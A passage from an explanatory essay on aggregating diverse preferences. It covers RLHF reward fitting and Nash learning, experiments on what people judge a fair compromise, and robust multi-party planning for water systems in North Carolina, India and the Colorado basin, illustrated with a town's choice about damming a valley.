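| The starting model's answers, limited drift | A multiple of β | About β/2 |
| Other answers, limited drift | About βB, with clipped rewards | About β/2 |
| Pairs in which one answer affects which other appears | No upper limit | About β/2 |

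(The entries describe worst cases for large β.)

The choice of method therefore matters less if developers collect fresh comparisons of their own model's answers than if they reuse comparisons from a very different model. But the constant factor could still be important. Gölz and colleagues report that their lower bound for the single reward also applies when the comparisons match the starting model, so for large β the single reward's worst case is at least about twice as bad as Nash learning's.

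The last row also concerns public rankings of language models. Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, fitted a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes on pairs of models, and it showed new and highly ranked models more often than others. Gölz and colleagues warn that when pairs are chosen this way, the top-ranked model could in principle be far less useful on average than one ranked below it. They don't show that this has happened.

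### Paraphrases and unanimous choices

The town's Borda count switched from the Dam to the Reserve when an official added a second Reserve with an uglier fence. RLHF has the same weakness, and near-copies are common there because a language model can phrase one answer in many ways. If paraphrases of one answer fill the comparison set, any answer that usually beats it will gain reward, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

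Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (*Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, 2025) studied this problem with made-up preferences over answers about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies of answers significantly changed the standard method's rewards for art and romance. Their alternative weights each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other candidate, so ten close paraphrases together get roughly the weight that one would get alone. With these weights, adding near-copies hardly changed the rewards.

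The repair resembles MacAskill and colleagues' idea of giving each option a size, and it has a similar difficulty, because someone has to decide how to measure the distance between answers. For example, two replies that differ only by the word "not" are nearly identical as text but have opposite meanings.

Maximal lotteries aren't affected by exact copies, but Halpern and colleagues point out that a near-copy can change them however close it is to the original. Suppose an answer loses to its only rival by 49.9 to 50.1 per cent, so the lottery always picks the rival. Adding a slightly better paraphrase of the losing answer, one that beats both by 50.1 to 49.9, makes the lottery always pick the paraphrase. The model's output then changes completely, though average utility hardly changes if the answers are about equally good.

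Real reward functions also can't score each answer separately, because they have to predict rewards for answers that nobody has compared. Halpern and colleagues describe how this can break even the Pareto principle. Suppose a reward function scores answers only by their length. If people usually prefer shorter answers, it will learn to reward brevity. It will then score a shorter answer above a longer one even when everyone prefers the longer one because the shorter one leaves out a vital warning. Luise Ge and colleagues proved that rewards that are linear in the features fail in this way for some sets of features and some populations. Their proof covers a broad family of fitting methods that includes the standard one. Later work extended the result to richer reward functions.

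A fitted reward can overrule a unanimous preference because the same few parameters have to fit every comparison, and many other comparisons may pull them the other way. The Borda count never does this, so a fitted reward can be worse than the voting rule it approximates.

### A high average with an unhappy minority

Distortion measures only average welfare. In the town, Nash learning and the single reward both have a ratio of 1 when β is 5, which is the best possible, but the Dam is still worth nothing to the 35 per cent of residents who hold Nature. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility "necessary, but not sufficient" for serving a diverse population.

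The guarantee for Nash learning also doesn't extend to groups within the population. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) tested this in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person and used the ratings to measure how satisfied each group would be. The groups overlapped and were defined by traits such as age, coffee expertise and working from home.

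| Method | Distortion for the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| Different mixtures of coffees for different groups | 1.08 |
| A coffee chosen at random | 1.12 |
| Nash learning for the whole population | 1.28 |

Nash learning raised average satisfaction compared with choosing at random, but it lowered satisfaction for several groups of drinkers, including the group it served worst.

Brodkey and colleagues' method, in the first row, uses a person's group memberships to choose the mixture of coffees to offer them. They prove that it can match Nash learning's guarantee for every listed group at the same time, even if the groups overlap. If nearly all the members of a group share a favourite, the group's distortion can approach 1. The method works because people can drink different coffees, so the town's council can't use it for its only valley.

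A planner who wants to protect minorities in a shared decision has to choose an objective other than average welfare, and one comparison per person may not provide enough information to apply it. As Halpern and colleagues explain, if choices split evenly between two answers, everyone may be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer one answer and half the other. An egalitarian would treat these situations very differently. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell them apart, because they show which preferences occur together in the same person. How long people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

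Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that a planner with richer information could maximise average welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group, assuming that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the same features. The weights can differ from person to person. This works because one list of numbers, recording how much a model's choices increase or reduce each feature, summarises the model's effect on everyone, and each person's welfare is a weighted sum of those numbers.

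In the town, a council that maximised average satisfaction but required at least 30 points for every value system would build the Mixed plan, and the average would be 4.5 points lower than without the requirement. But to apply the requirement, the council has to know how each group scores the plans, which it can't learn from pooled choices alone.

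## What people judge to be a good compromise

Whether the town's residents would accept a lower average so that nobody is left with nothing is an empirical question. Economists and psychologists have asked people about trade-offs like this one for decades. Few participants want the highest total regardless of what happens to the worst-off, but what they want instead varies between experiments.

### The weighted sum against the Nash product

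Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people to choose between the two rules' recommendations without naming the rules. Participants read that a local health department wanted advice on three proposals affecting three groups of 33 people, and they picked the "best compromise". Depending on the scenario, the proposals shortened waits for an appointment, shortened journeys, cut costs or lengthened lives, by different amounts for each group.

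Moore and colleagues generated their scenarios by computer, rather than choosing them by hand as philosophers usually do. In the "focused" set every gain was 1, 51 or 101, and in the "random" set it could be any number from 1 to 101. From each set they drew 18 scenarios in which the weighted sum and the Nash product (here, the three groups' gains multiplied together) were highest for different proposals, and 16 in which they weren't.

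The focused scenarios had four conditions, with 102 participants in each. Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a bar chart in which the option with the highest sum had the largest area, a three-dimensional chart in which the option with the highest product had the largest volume, or both charts.

| Charts | Chose the Nash product's favourite | Chose the sum's favourite | Chose the third proposal | Chose the shared favourite when the rules agreed |
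|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17% | 29% | 42% |
| Area | 76% | 12% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 15% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% | 76% |

The Nash product won by a wide margin in every condition. The charts don't seem to have pushed people towards the rule they depicted, since the product did best among those who saw only the chart designed for the sum. But the answers without charts are noisy. In one scenario, 29 per cent chose the third proposal, which gave the groups 51, 1 and 1, even though another proposal gave each group 51. This suggests a good deal of guessing.

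The two rules disagreed in 162 of the 19,657 focused scenarios, or 0.8 per cent, and in about 17 per cent of the random ones. Moore and colleagues also converted three existing collections of moral judgements into the same form. The rules disagreed in 15 per cent of cases in one collection and in about 1 per cent in each of the other two. The choice of rule often makes no difference, usually because one proposal is good for nearly everybody. But these rates depend heavily on how the researchers turn a case into numbers. The disputes that reach a council are also not a random sample, because they tend to be ones, like the valley, in which the option with the highest total leaves somebody with almost nothing.

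### Other rules that fit the same answers

With possible gains of 1, 51 and 101, the sum and the product rank two outcomes in opposite orders in only one case. The sum is higher for gains of 101, 101 and 1 (203, against 153 for 51 each), while the product is higher for 51 each. Somebody who follows maximin or simply likes equal shares also chooses 51 for everyone. If maximin breaks ties by looking at the second-worst-off group, it ranks every set of focused gains in the same order as the Nash product.

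Only the random scenarios can properly distinguish between those two rules. Moore and colleagues report that people in those scenarios showed the same preference for the product over the sum, and a strong preference for the product over maximin.

They also tested a formula that takes the average gain and subtracts a penalty for the average gap between groups. Whenever this formula and the Nash product favoured different options, participants preferred the product's choice. But when the penalty had 20 or 30 per cent of the weight, the two always favoured the same option. *Does the Gini index represent …* (2024) reports a web experiment in which the median participant's preferences almost perfectly matched a welfare function based on the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. With three equal groups, the usual form of that function is the penalty formula with a weight of 25 per cent.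 The two experiments may therefore have found much the same attitude under different names. In the town, the penalty formula with that weight gives the Mixed plan about 33 points and the Dam about 25.

A utilitarian could also have chosen the equal proposal, because the hundredth day cut from a waiting list may matter less than the first. If the benefit grows with the square root of the days saved, the total benefit is 21.4 for three gains of 51 days and 21.1 for gains of 101, 101 and 1. Participants who reasoned this way were adding up welfare, as the weighted sum requires, but didn't accept the numbers on the screen as a measure of welfare.

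### Choosing without knowing one's place

Older experiments mostly concern income, and several imitate Rawls's veil of ignorance. *Empirical research on ethical preferences* (Schokkaert and Tarroux, 2021) reviews a 1987 study by Frohlich, Oppenheimer and colleagues, in which small groups discussed four principles before learning what they would earn. The principles were to maximise the lowest income, the average income, the average with a guaranteed floor, or the average with a limit on the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. All 27 groups reached agreement, and 25 chose the average with a floor, as did 109 of the 149 individuals (73 per cent).

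Bruner's *Decisions behind the veil* found wide support both for maximising total utility and for Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, but participants gave total utility priority. Moore and colleagues summarise the result as showing that people cared more about the total than about the least advantaged person.

The two findings are compatible if people want a high total that leaves nobody destitute. Someone with that view will look like a utilitarian when the only alternative is maximin and the worst-off are doing tolerably, and like a supporter of the Nash product when the highest total leaves one group with a gain of 1. An experiment by Traub and colleagues with 252 students in Hannover somewhat supports this reading. The students ranked twelve sets of five incomes, and the table gives the average Borda scores of four of these sets, out of a possible 11 points. Some students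 would receive one of the five incomes by chance, while others acted as planners for other people.

| Incomes (thousands) | Average | Which rule selects it | Points, own income at stake | Points, as planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 30, 40, 125, 125 | 64 | Highest average | 3.37 | 4.02 |
| 35, 35, 35, 45, 90 | 48 | Highest average with any floor up to 35 | 9.67 | 8.80 |
| 35, 35, 50, 55, 60 | 47 | Nash product; maximin with the tie-break | 9.40 | 8.65 |
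| 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 30 | Complete equality | 5.50 | 5.30 |

The set with the highest average ranked near the bottom in both roles. The set selected by the floor rule came first, and the set selected by the Nash product came a close second, so these students rejected the plain average but didn't clearly favour either alternative.

A large German study by Muller and Renes fits this pattern less well. About half of its varied sample chose the most equal allocation, 40 per cent chose maximin, and only 10 per cent maximised total income.

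### Why the answers differ

The variation is partly due to the options people are given. PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023) describes a DeepMind experiment that offered only two principles for AI systems, helping the worst-off or maximising the overall benefit. Anyone who wanted a high total with a guaranteed minimum for everyone could not choose it.

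Schokkaert and Tarroux repeatedly find that people who imagine drawing a random place in society also answer differently from people who judge it from outside. Outside observers are generally more willing to accept a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one as an improvement. In a Barcelona survey about health, they also put more weight on preventing deaths. In another study, people in the United States, Russia, Taiwan and China voted on changes that raised some incomes and lowered none, which the Pareto principle, applied to incomes, would favour. Behind the veil of ignorance, they rejected about 10 per cent of these changes. Once they knew their positions and could see who would get ahead of them, the rejection rate ranged from 7 per cent in the United States to 28 per cent in China.

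The stakes may matter too. In an American experiment with consumer items, *Comparison of Frames for Choosing a Social Welfare Function* found that the utilitarian rule generally got at least as much support as maximin, and that putting participants behind a veil of ignorance didn't raise support for maximin when the goods were of minor value. Rawls meant his argument for maximin to apply to liberties and life prospects.

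Wording can have an even larger effect. Pirttilä and Uusitalo measured Finns' attitudes to inequality on a scale where 0 corresponds to the plain sum, 1 to the Nash product, and very high numbers to maximin. When they asked about taxing high earners to help low earners, with much of the money lost in the transfer, the typical answer was below 0.5, on the utilitarian side of the Nash product. When they asked the same people to choose between two wage distributions, the typical answer was above 3, well on the maximin side. The town's choice might not change, because the formula for combining a jury's ratings uses the same kind of scale and selects the Mixed plan across most of this range. But the gap between the two answers is a reason to doubt that a survey can identify an exact rule.

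Some answers fit none of the main rules. Amiel and Cowell asked 620 students in Germany, Sweden, Britain and Israel whether a community with incomes of 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13 would be better off with 1, 5, 6, 10 and 13. The change keeps the sum the same and raises the Nash product, yet only 47 per cent said yes. Many seem to have noticed that the poorest person had fallen further behind the next poorest.

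### Learning to call a result fair

Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993), in *Focal Points and Bargaining*, give a reason to be wary of the word "fair". Pairs of Michigan students each demanded a number of lottery tickets for a cash prize. If the two demands were compatible, both players got what they asked for, and otherwise they usually got nothing. Four theories of bargaining pointed to different divisions:

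- equal gains, which maximin selects: 4.1 tickets each
- an equal fraction of the most each player could get: 6.8 and 3.4
- the Nash product: 8.4 and 2.9
- the highest total: 9.9 and 2.1

Each group of twelve students first played ten practice games against simulated opponents, which drew the group towards one of these divisions. They then played forty games against real players. Groups that started near the division with equal gains or the one with the highest total moved away from it, towards a range of stable outcomes that included the other two divisions.

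Demands near the limit of what was available succeeded only some of the time, so divisions close to the Nash solution were the hardest for a student to improve on by changing their own demand. The students were responding to this incentive, often even when the difference was worth a fraction of a penny, so their choices don't show that they endorsed the Nash product.

After the game, Binmore and colleagues asked the students what a fair division would have been. Across the 21 groups, the typical "fair" claim rose almost one for one with the typical claim at the end of play, so groups that had arrived at different divisions called different divisions fair. Only 35 per cent of students thought that people ought to "play fair" in such a game, and the rest accepted the use of bargaining power. People in a town that had used either the weighted sum or maximin for twenty years might likewise report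 that its decisions were fair.

### What approval is worth

Schokkaert and Tarroux point out that majority support doesn't make a principle right, although a democracy can hardly put one into practice without it. They add that surveys can correct for the narrow background of the professors whose intuitions usually appear in the literature. Approval matters more when the question is whether a rule accommodates people, because one standard for accommodation is whether those who lose out find the rule acceptable. Moore and colleagues' participants belonged to none of the three groups and lost nothing under any proposal, so their answers show what American spectators, rather than the people who lose out, consider a good compromise.

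Asking for a "compromise" may itself have favoured balanced proposals, and participants might have answered differently if asked which proposal the department should adopt. In the version for language models, the instructions added that several parties might have to accept slightly worse outcomes "to best balance the desires of the group". First reactions can also change on reflection. In small British studies that Schokkaert and Tarroux describe, people became less averse to health inequality after seeing what their answers implied and hearing arguments about them, as the researchers had expected.

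Language models are a poor substitute for asking people. A 2023 version of GPT-4 never chose the option with the highest sum when the two rules disagreed, but when they agreed, it chose the option both ranked first only 40 to 65 per cent of the time. Newer models have other biases. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) compared how models and people judge divisions of goods, and found that most models were more likely than people to call a division fair if nobody envied anybody else's share, and less likely to call it fair by other standards.

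The largest gap is that the three groups in the health scenarios didn't differ in their values. They all wanted shorter waits and cheaper visits, and differed only in how much they would get. None of them thought that another group's gain was wrong. A resident who regards the Dam as a crime against the river may still object to a smaller one, just as Emma would object to donating only half the holiday money. People may also give values less weight than other claims. In a study by Yaari and Bar-Hillel, Israeli students thought redistribution was more legitimate when people differed in their needs than when they differed in their tastes, and it isn't obvious whether a moral conviction is more like a need or a taste.

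To test this, an experiment could recruit people who disagree about a real question, such as how to divide a research budget between animal welfare and medicine, with actual money at stake. The participants would supply the scores by choosing between gambles or trade-offs, and would say how bad it would be if nothing happened. The researchers would then pick options that the sum, the Nash product, maximin and a floor rule rank differently, as they do in the valley. A second set of groups would consider options with the same scores, but for something they all want, such as shorter waits.

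Each participant would judge the options first as an outsider and then as a member of the group that holds their view. After the decision, the researchers would record whether the losers accepted it, whether they would give up part of their payment to overturn it, and whether they would agree to use the same rule again. They would ask again some months later to see how much of the acceptance was habit. If losers accepted the option that maximized the Nash product about equally often in both sets of groups, the preference that Moore and colleagues found would extend to moral disagreement. If acceptance fell sharply only where people disagreed about right and wrong, we could learn little from the health scenarios about how to decide between Prosperity and Nature.

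## Tests in water and transport planning

Water planners apply robust rules to decisions that several parties share, using data on real reservoirs and budgets. They mainly test plans against an uncertain future rather than conflicting moral convictions. Their results can therefore show whether caution about the future also helps the parties who would otherwise do worst.

### Searching for plans, then testing them

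RAND's definition of deep uncertainty includes disagreement about values as well as ignorance about the facts. Planners deal with ignorance by testing each plan in many possible futures, and with disagreement by keeping the objectives separate instead of adding them up.

The basic method, robust decision making, starts with a list of candidate plans. Analysts simulate each plan in many futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and revise it. Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, explain that it can be hard to draw up a good list when objectives conflict. In many-objective robust decision making, a computer finds the candidates. For a decision with several parties, the method has four steps:

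1. Analysts specify the objectives, the available actions and the uncertain factors.
2. A search program generates random plans, then combines and alters the better ones. It drops dominated plans.
3. Analysts simulate the remaining plans in anything from a few hundred to several million futures and calculate how robust each plan is.
4. They identify the conditions that make plans fail and compare the results for each party. If nobody likes the trade-offs, they return to the first step.

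As Spizzirri objected, this only postpones the argument about weights, but by then people can see what each plan would cost them.

The second step of the original method searches for plans assuming a single reference future. A second version repeats the search for several futures, including some in which the first plans failed, and a third searches directly for plans that are robust across a whole set of futures. Bartholomew and Kwakkel compared all three on an invented problem, in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a shallow lake that could change permanently. The greater the role of robustness in the search, the more robust the plans were in later tests, but the worse they did in individual reference futures. Letting the town adjust its emissions over time made the plans more robust but did not reduce this loss of performance in the reference futures.

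### Four utilities in North Carolina

Raleigh, Durham, Cary and the Orange Water and Sewer Authority (OWASA), which serves Chapel Hill and Carrboro, supply water to well over a million people in the Research Triangle region of North Carolina. Cary has the only intake on Jordan Lake, one of the region's two large reservoirs, so the others can use the lake in a drought only by buying treated water from Cary. Each utility can also restrict water use, save money in a contingency fund and buy insurance.

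*Beyond optimality* (Herman, Zeff and colleagues, 2014) tested plans for managing droughts up to 2025. The plans came from a search that varied river flows but kept everything else, such as the growth of demand, at the planners' best estimates. Herman and colleagues found that modest departures from those estimates could make the plans perform much worse, and the damage could fall very unevenly across the region.

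Trindade, Reed and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing regional drought vulnerabilities and multi-city robustness conflicts using many-objective optimization*, then changed the search to also vary the other uncertain factors. Trindade's dissertation, *Advancing Regional Water Supply Portfolio Management and Cooperative Infrastructure Investment Pathways* (2019), gives the full details. Both searches had five objectives: keep the reservoirs from running low, restrict water use rarely, claim little of Jordan Lake's water, and limit both the average and the worst-case cost of droughts.

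For the final test, the team drew 10,000 combinations of 13 uncertain factors and paired each with 1,000 series of river flows, making 10 million simulated futures. A utility passed under one of the 10,000 combinations if it met three requirements:

- It had at least a 99 per cent chance of keeping its reservoirs above a fifth of their capacity.
- It restricted water use in no more than 20 per cent of years.
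- Its drought costs stayed below 5 per cent of annual revenue in all but the worst 1 per cent of cases.

A plan's robustness for a utility is the share of the 10,000 combinations under which that utility passes. The table gives each utility's highest robustness under any plan.

| Utility | Daily demand in 2013 (million gallons) | Expected demand in 2025 | Best robustness, original search | Best robustness, wider search |
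|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raleigh | 57.4 | 76.2 | 18% | 59% |
| Durham | 27.5 | 34.9 | 39% | 85% |
| Cary | 23.1 | 34.0 | 86% | 100% |
| OWASA | 8.0 | 9.0 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

These percentages aren't probabilities. The team varied demand growth from half to twice the projected rate, so if the samples cover that range evenly, demand grows faster than planners expected in two-thirds of them. A narrower range would have made every plan look more robust.

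The original search already included a form of maximin. *Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change* (Reed and Herman, 2016) explains that the search scored each plan by the result for the worst-performing utility, so that the others would do at least as well. Yet Raleigh could pass in at most 18 per cent of the combinations, while OWASA could pass in nearly all. Protecting the worst-performing utility under the expected conditions did little to protect it when conditions changed.

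### What the wider search changed

The original search produced 84 plans and the wider one 2,954. None of the original plans met the utilities' requirements on average across the 10 million futures, even after Trindade lowered the reliability requirement from 99 to 98.5 per cent. Seven plans from the wider search did, but the new plans generally had higher average costs and needed a larger share of Jordan Lake.

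Part of the gain came from making the plans adaptable. Each week, a utility estimates its risk of running short over the coming year, and it restricts use or buys water from Cary once that risk passes a set level. The same plan leads to different actions in a wet decade and a dry one. A decision like the town's offers less room to adapt, because the town can't easily reverse it after flooding the valley.

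No single plan produced the best figures for all four utilities. Trindade and colleagues report that maximising one utility's robustness can strongly degrade the robustness of the others. Plans that were better for Raleigh and Durham were often worse for Cary, because they required Cary to supply more water. Disaster Risk Gateway's *Robustness Conflicts* defines such a conflict as occurring when a strategy has "unacceptable compromises to some cooperating actors".

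The wider search eased these conflicts. It found four compromise plans that kept every utility close to its own best robustness figure, whereas the best compromise from the original search left the region much less robust. Under the new compromises, Raleigh and Durham would restrict use and buy water from Cary fairly often, and would need large contingency funds to cover the cost. Their customers would be better protected against a severe shortage but would face more frequent restrictions. Whether they would be better off overall depends on how much they mind restrictions, which the robustness figures don't reflect as long as the utility stays within its limit.

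The growth rate of demand affected the plans' success more than any climate factor did. Herman and colleagues estimated that slowing growth from about 3 to 2.4 per cent a year would make the utilities substantially more robust and ease tensions between them. In Trindade's later tests, if growth stayed at least a fifth below the projected rate, Durham, Cary and OWASA could all reach 100 per cent, and several plans took Raleigh above 80 per cent. Slower growth reduces scarcity, and therefore conflict between the utilities, whichever rule they use.

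All of this assumes that the utilities keep to the plan. *Navigating Regional Robustness Conflicts By Discovering Cooperative Safe Operating Spaces* warns that a coordinated plan may be vulnerable if even one utility stops cooperating. A plan that withstands drought can still fail if Cary decides it is giving up too much and withdraws. The robustness calculation doesn't test for this unless analysts also simulate a utility's withdrawal.

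Like the groups in the health scenarios, the four utilities also want much the same things, namely reliable water and stable finances.

### A canal between two river basins

The parties' priorities differ more in southern India, where the authorities have proposed a very large project to carry water from Inchampalli to Nagarjuna Sagar. In *How Should Diverse Stakeholder Interests Shape Evaluations of Complex Water Resources Systems*, Sunkara, Singh and colleagues (2023) compared the authorities' plan, plans found by computer search, and no transfer. They ranked these options by several measures of robustness, each reflecting a party's priorities, an economic or ecological sector, and an attitude to risk.

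Transferring no water between basins was the least robust option for water supply, with an average shortfall of 17 per cent of historical demand. But in the rankings that assumed strong risk aversion, it was a robust choice for 6 of the 12 combinations of party and sector. The main conflict was between the ecological needs of the donor basin and the social and economic needs of the receiving basin.

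Caution can therefore drive parties apart. Someone who most fears that the donor river will run too low has a reason to oppose the canal, while someone who most fears that farms in the other basin will go dry has a reason to build it. Both could use maximin and reach opposite conclusions because they are guarding against different disasters, so telling them to be more robust wouldn't settle their disagreement.

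Sunkara and colleagues found that compromise plans from the computer search balanced the parties' requirements better than either the official plan or no transfer. But if the talks fail, there will probably be no transfer. Parties content with that outcome would have a strong bargaining position, so the parties might not agree to a plan that balances everyone's requirements in the analysis.

### Which measure of robustness to use on the Colorado

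The operating rules for Lake Mead and Lake Powell, two drought-depleted reservoirs on the Colorado River, were due to expire in 2026. Bonham, Kasprzyk and colleagues (2023) studied rules for deciding how much to cut deliveries from Lake Mead when water is short, in *Interactive and Multimetric Robustness Tradeoffs in the Colorado River Basin*. Which rule ranked as most robust could depend on how robustness was measured. When the researchers set the performance requirements in advance and used only one type of measure, as earlier studies had done, the rules they got led to severe, unexpected shortages.

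In one proposed method, the people involved look at many measures before deciding which ones matter to them. A web application lets them explore the trade-offs, revise their requirements and remove rules that do badly. In a trial run, this process narrowed the choice to four robust alternatives. Bonham's (2023) related dissertation, *Empowering Participatory Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, tests Lake Mead policies in 500 futures and uses machine learning to help negotiators find compromises.

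People who see the results before choosing a measure are less likely to be surprised by a shortage, but they can also pick whichever measure favours the rule they already wanted. For example, a state that would bear most of the cuts could insist on a measure based only on the deepest cut. People would then continue their disagreement about values by arguing over measures, although everyone could see what each measure implies.

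The North Carolina utilities faced a similar choice. Reed and Herman applied several measures to the same set of plans, and only the measure that checks several requirements at once selected a plan that met the utilities' requirements. That measure had an obvious advantage, since it rewards plans for meeting requirements of this kind.

### Robust to drought and robust to disagreement

A plan can perform well in many futures without serving many value systems, and vice versa. Suppose the town's scores for the Dam and the Mixed plan hold only if rainfall is normal. In a long drought, the Dam would score 90 for Prosperity, 0 for Nature and 50 for Equality, while the Mixed plan, whose wetland would dry out, would score 30, 15 and 25.

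| | Dam | Mixed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, normal rainfall | 55 | 50.5 |
| Weighted average, long drought | 50.5 | 23.75 |
| Lowest score, normal rainfall | 0 | 30 |
| Lowest score, long drought | 0 | 15 |

A planner who averages the residents' scores first and then guards against the worst weather will build the Dam, which loses only 4.5 points in a drought. A planner who looks at the worst-served residents in each kind of weather will choose the Mixed plan. Both use maximin, but the first applies it only to futures, while the second applies it to value systems as well. The Dam's value to Nature's residents is stable, but it is zero in every kind of weather.

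To protect against both dangers, analysts have to score every party separately in every future, as the North Carolina team did. If they combine the parties into a single regional score before testing the plans, they can no longer tell whether a plan fails the same people every time.

Even separate scores don't show whether people are satisfied. In the North Carolina studies, a plan succeeds when a model predicts that it will meet the utilities' requirements. The researchers didn't measure whether customers would be happier with the robust plans than with plans designed for expected conditions. *Distributional outcomes of urban heat island reduction pathways under climate extremes*, a more recent study of cities during heatwaves by Eyni, Zaitchik and colleagues, considers costs, carbon emissions and health, and also how the effects are distributed. That can help a city see who gains from planting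 trees or painting roofs white, but residents who gain may still dislike the result.

Supporters of robust planning expect much of the benefit to come from the discussions around the model. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that experts, decision-makers and the public can repair broken conversations between them by working out robust solutions together. If he is right, residents might accept a robust plan because they helped to shape it. They might also have accepted a plan that maximised a weighted sum if they had helped to choose the weights. A fair test of robust rules would therefore have to give residents the same chance to take part under both methods.

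### Dutch commuters and their values

Planners can also try to infer people's values from their choices. In *Computer Says I Don't Know*, Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus used a 2017 experiment in which 99 regular car commuters in the Netherlands said whether they supported or opposed each of 16 transport policies. Every policy raised or lowered vehicle tax by €300 a year, commuting time by 20 minutes a day, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by five a year.

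The researchers fitted a statistical model that sorts people into classes and estimates what each class cares about. It found three:

- About 14 per cent cared mainly about lower taxes.
- About 65 per cent wanted improvements on all four counts, especially fewer serious injuries.
- About 22 per cent cared mostly about shorter journeys.

The standard statistical test favoured four or more classes, but the researchers stopped at three because more would have been hard to interpret. The designer of such a system therefore helps decide how many moral outlooks it represents.

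They then compared two imaginary AI systems that choose policies for society. One uses a single set of preferences for everybody. The other, which is "morally uncertain", scores each policy separately for the three classes and weights the scores by class size. The two systems ranked the 16 original policies in the same order. Of 5,000 randomly generated pairs of policies, the systems ranked 85 (1.7 per cent) differently. In the three of those pairs that the researchers describe in detail, the single-class system ranked the policy with quicker journeys higher, and the morally uncertain system ranked the safer policy higher.

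The systems agree so often because both maximise a weighted sum. Each class's score is a weighted sum of the four effects, so adding the three classes' scores produces another weighted sum of the same effects. The published scores imply the following weights.

| Share of total weight | Vehicle tax | Commuting time | Serious injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-class system | 29% | 15% | 33% | 23% |
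| Uncertain system | 28% | 14% | 33% | 25% |

The uncertain system thus behaves exactly like one that is certain of slightly different values. It distinguishes three outlooks when it collects the data but merges them into one before it makes a decision. The experiment tests whether dividing people into classes improves the estimate of a single objective, and does not test a robust rule.

One of the original policies lowers taxes and shortens journeys but leads to more injuries and deaths, and another does the opposite. Both systems rank the safer policy higher, although the two smaller classes, who make up a little over a third of the sample, prefer the cheaper and faster one. Minimax regret would also choose the safer policy, but only narrowly. The safer policy's largest shortfall for any class is 3.8 points, compared with 4.1 for the other policy. These figures are themselves uncertain,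 because the model gives larger scores to people who choose more consistently, whether or not they have more to lose.

Martinho and colleagues generally favour the uncertain system because the three-class model explains the commuters' choices better, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. That is a good reason to think the model describes the commuters more accurately. But the researchers didn't ask the commuters which system's decisions they would prefer, and the tax-minded and time-minded classes might see little difference between the two systems, since both overrule them on the same policies.
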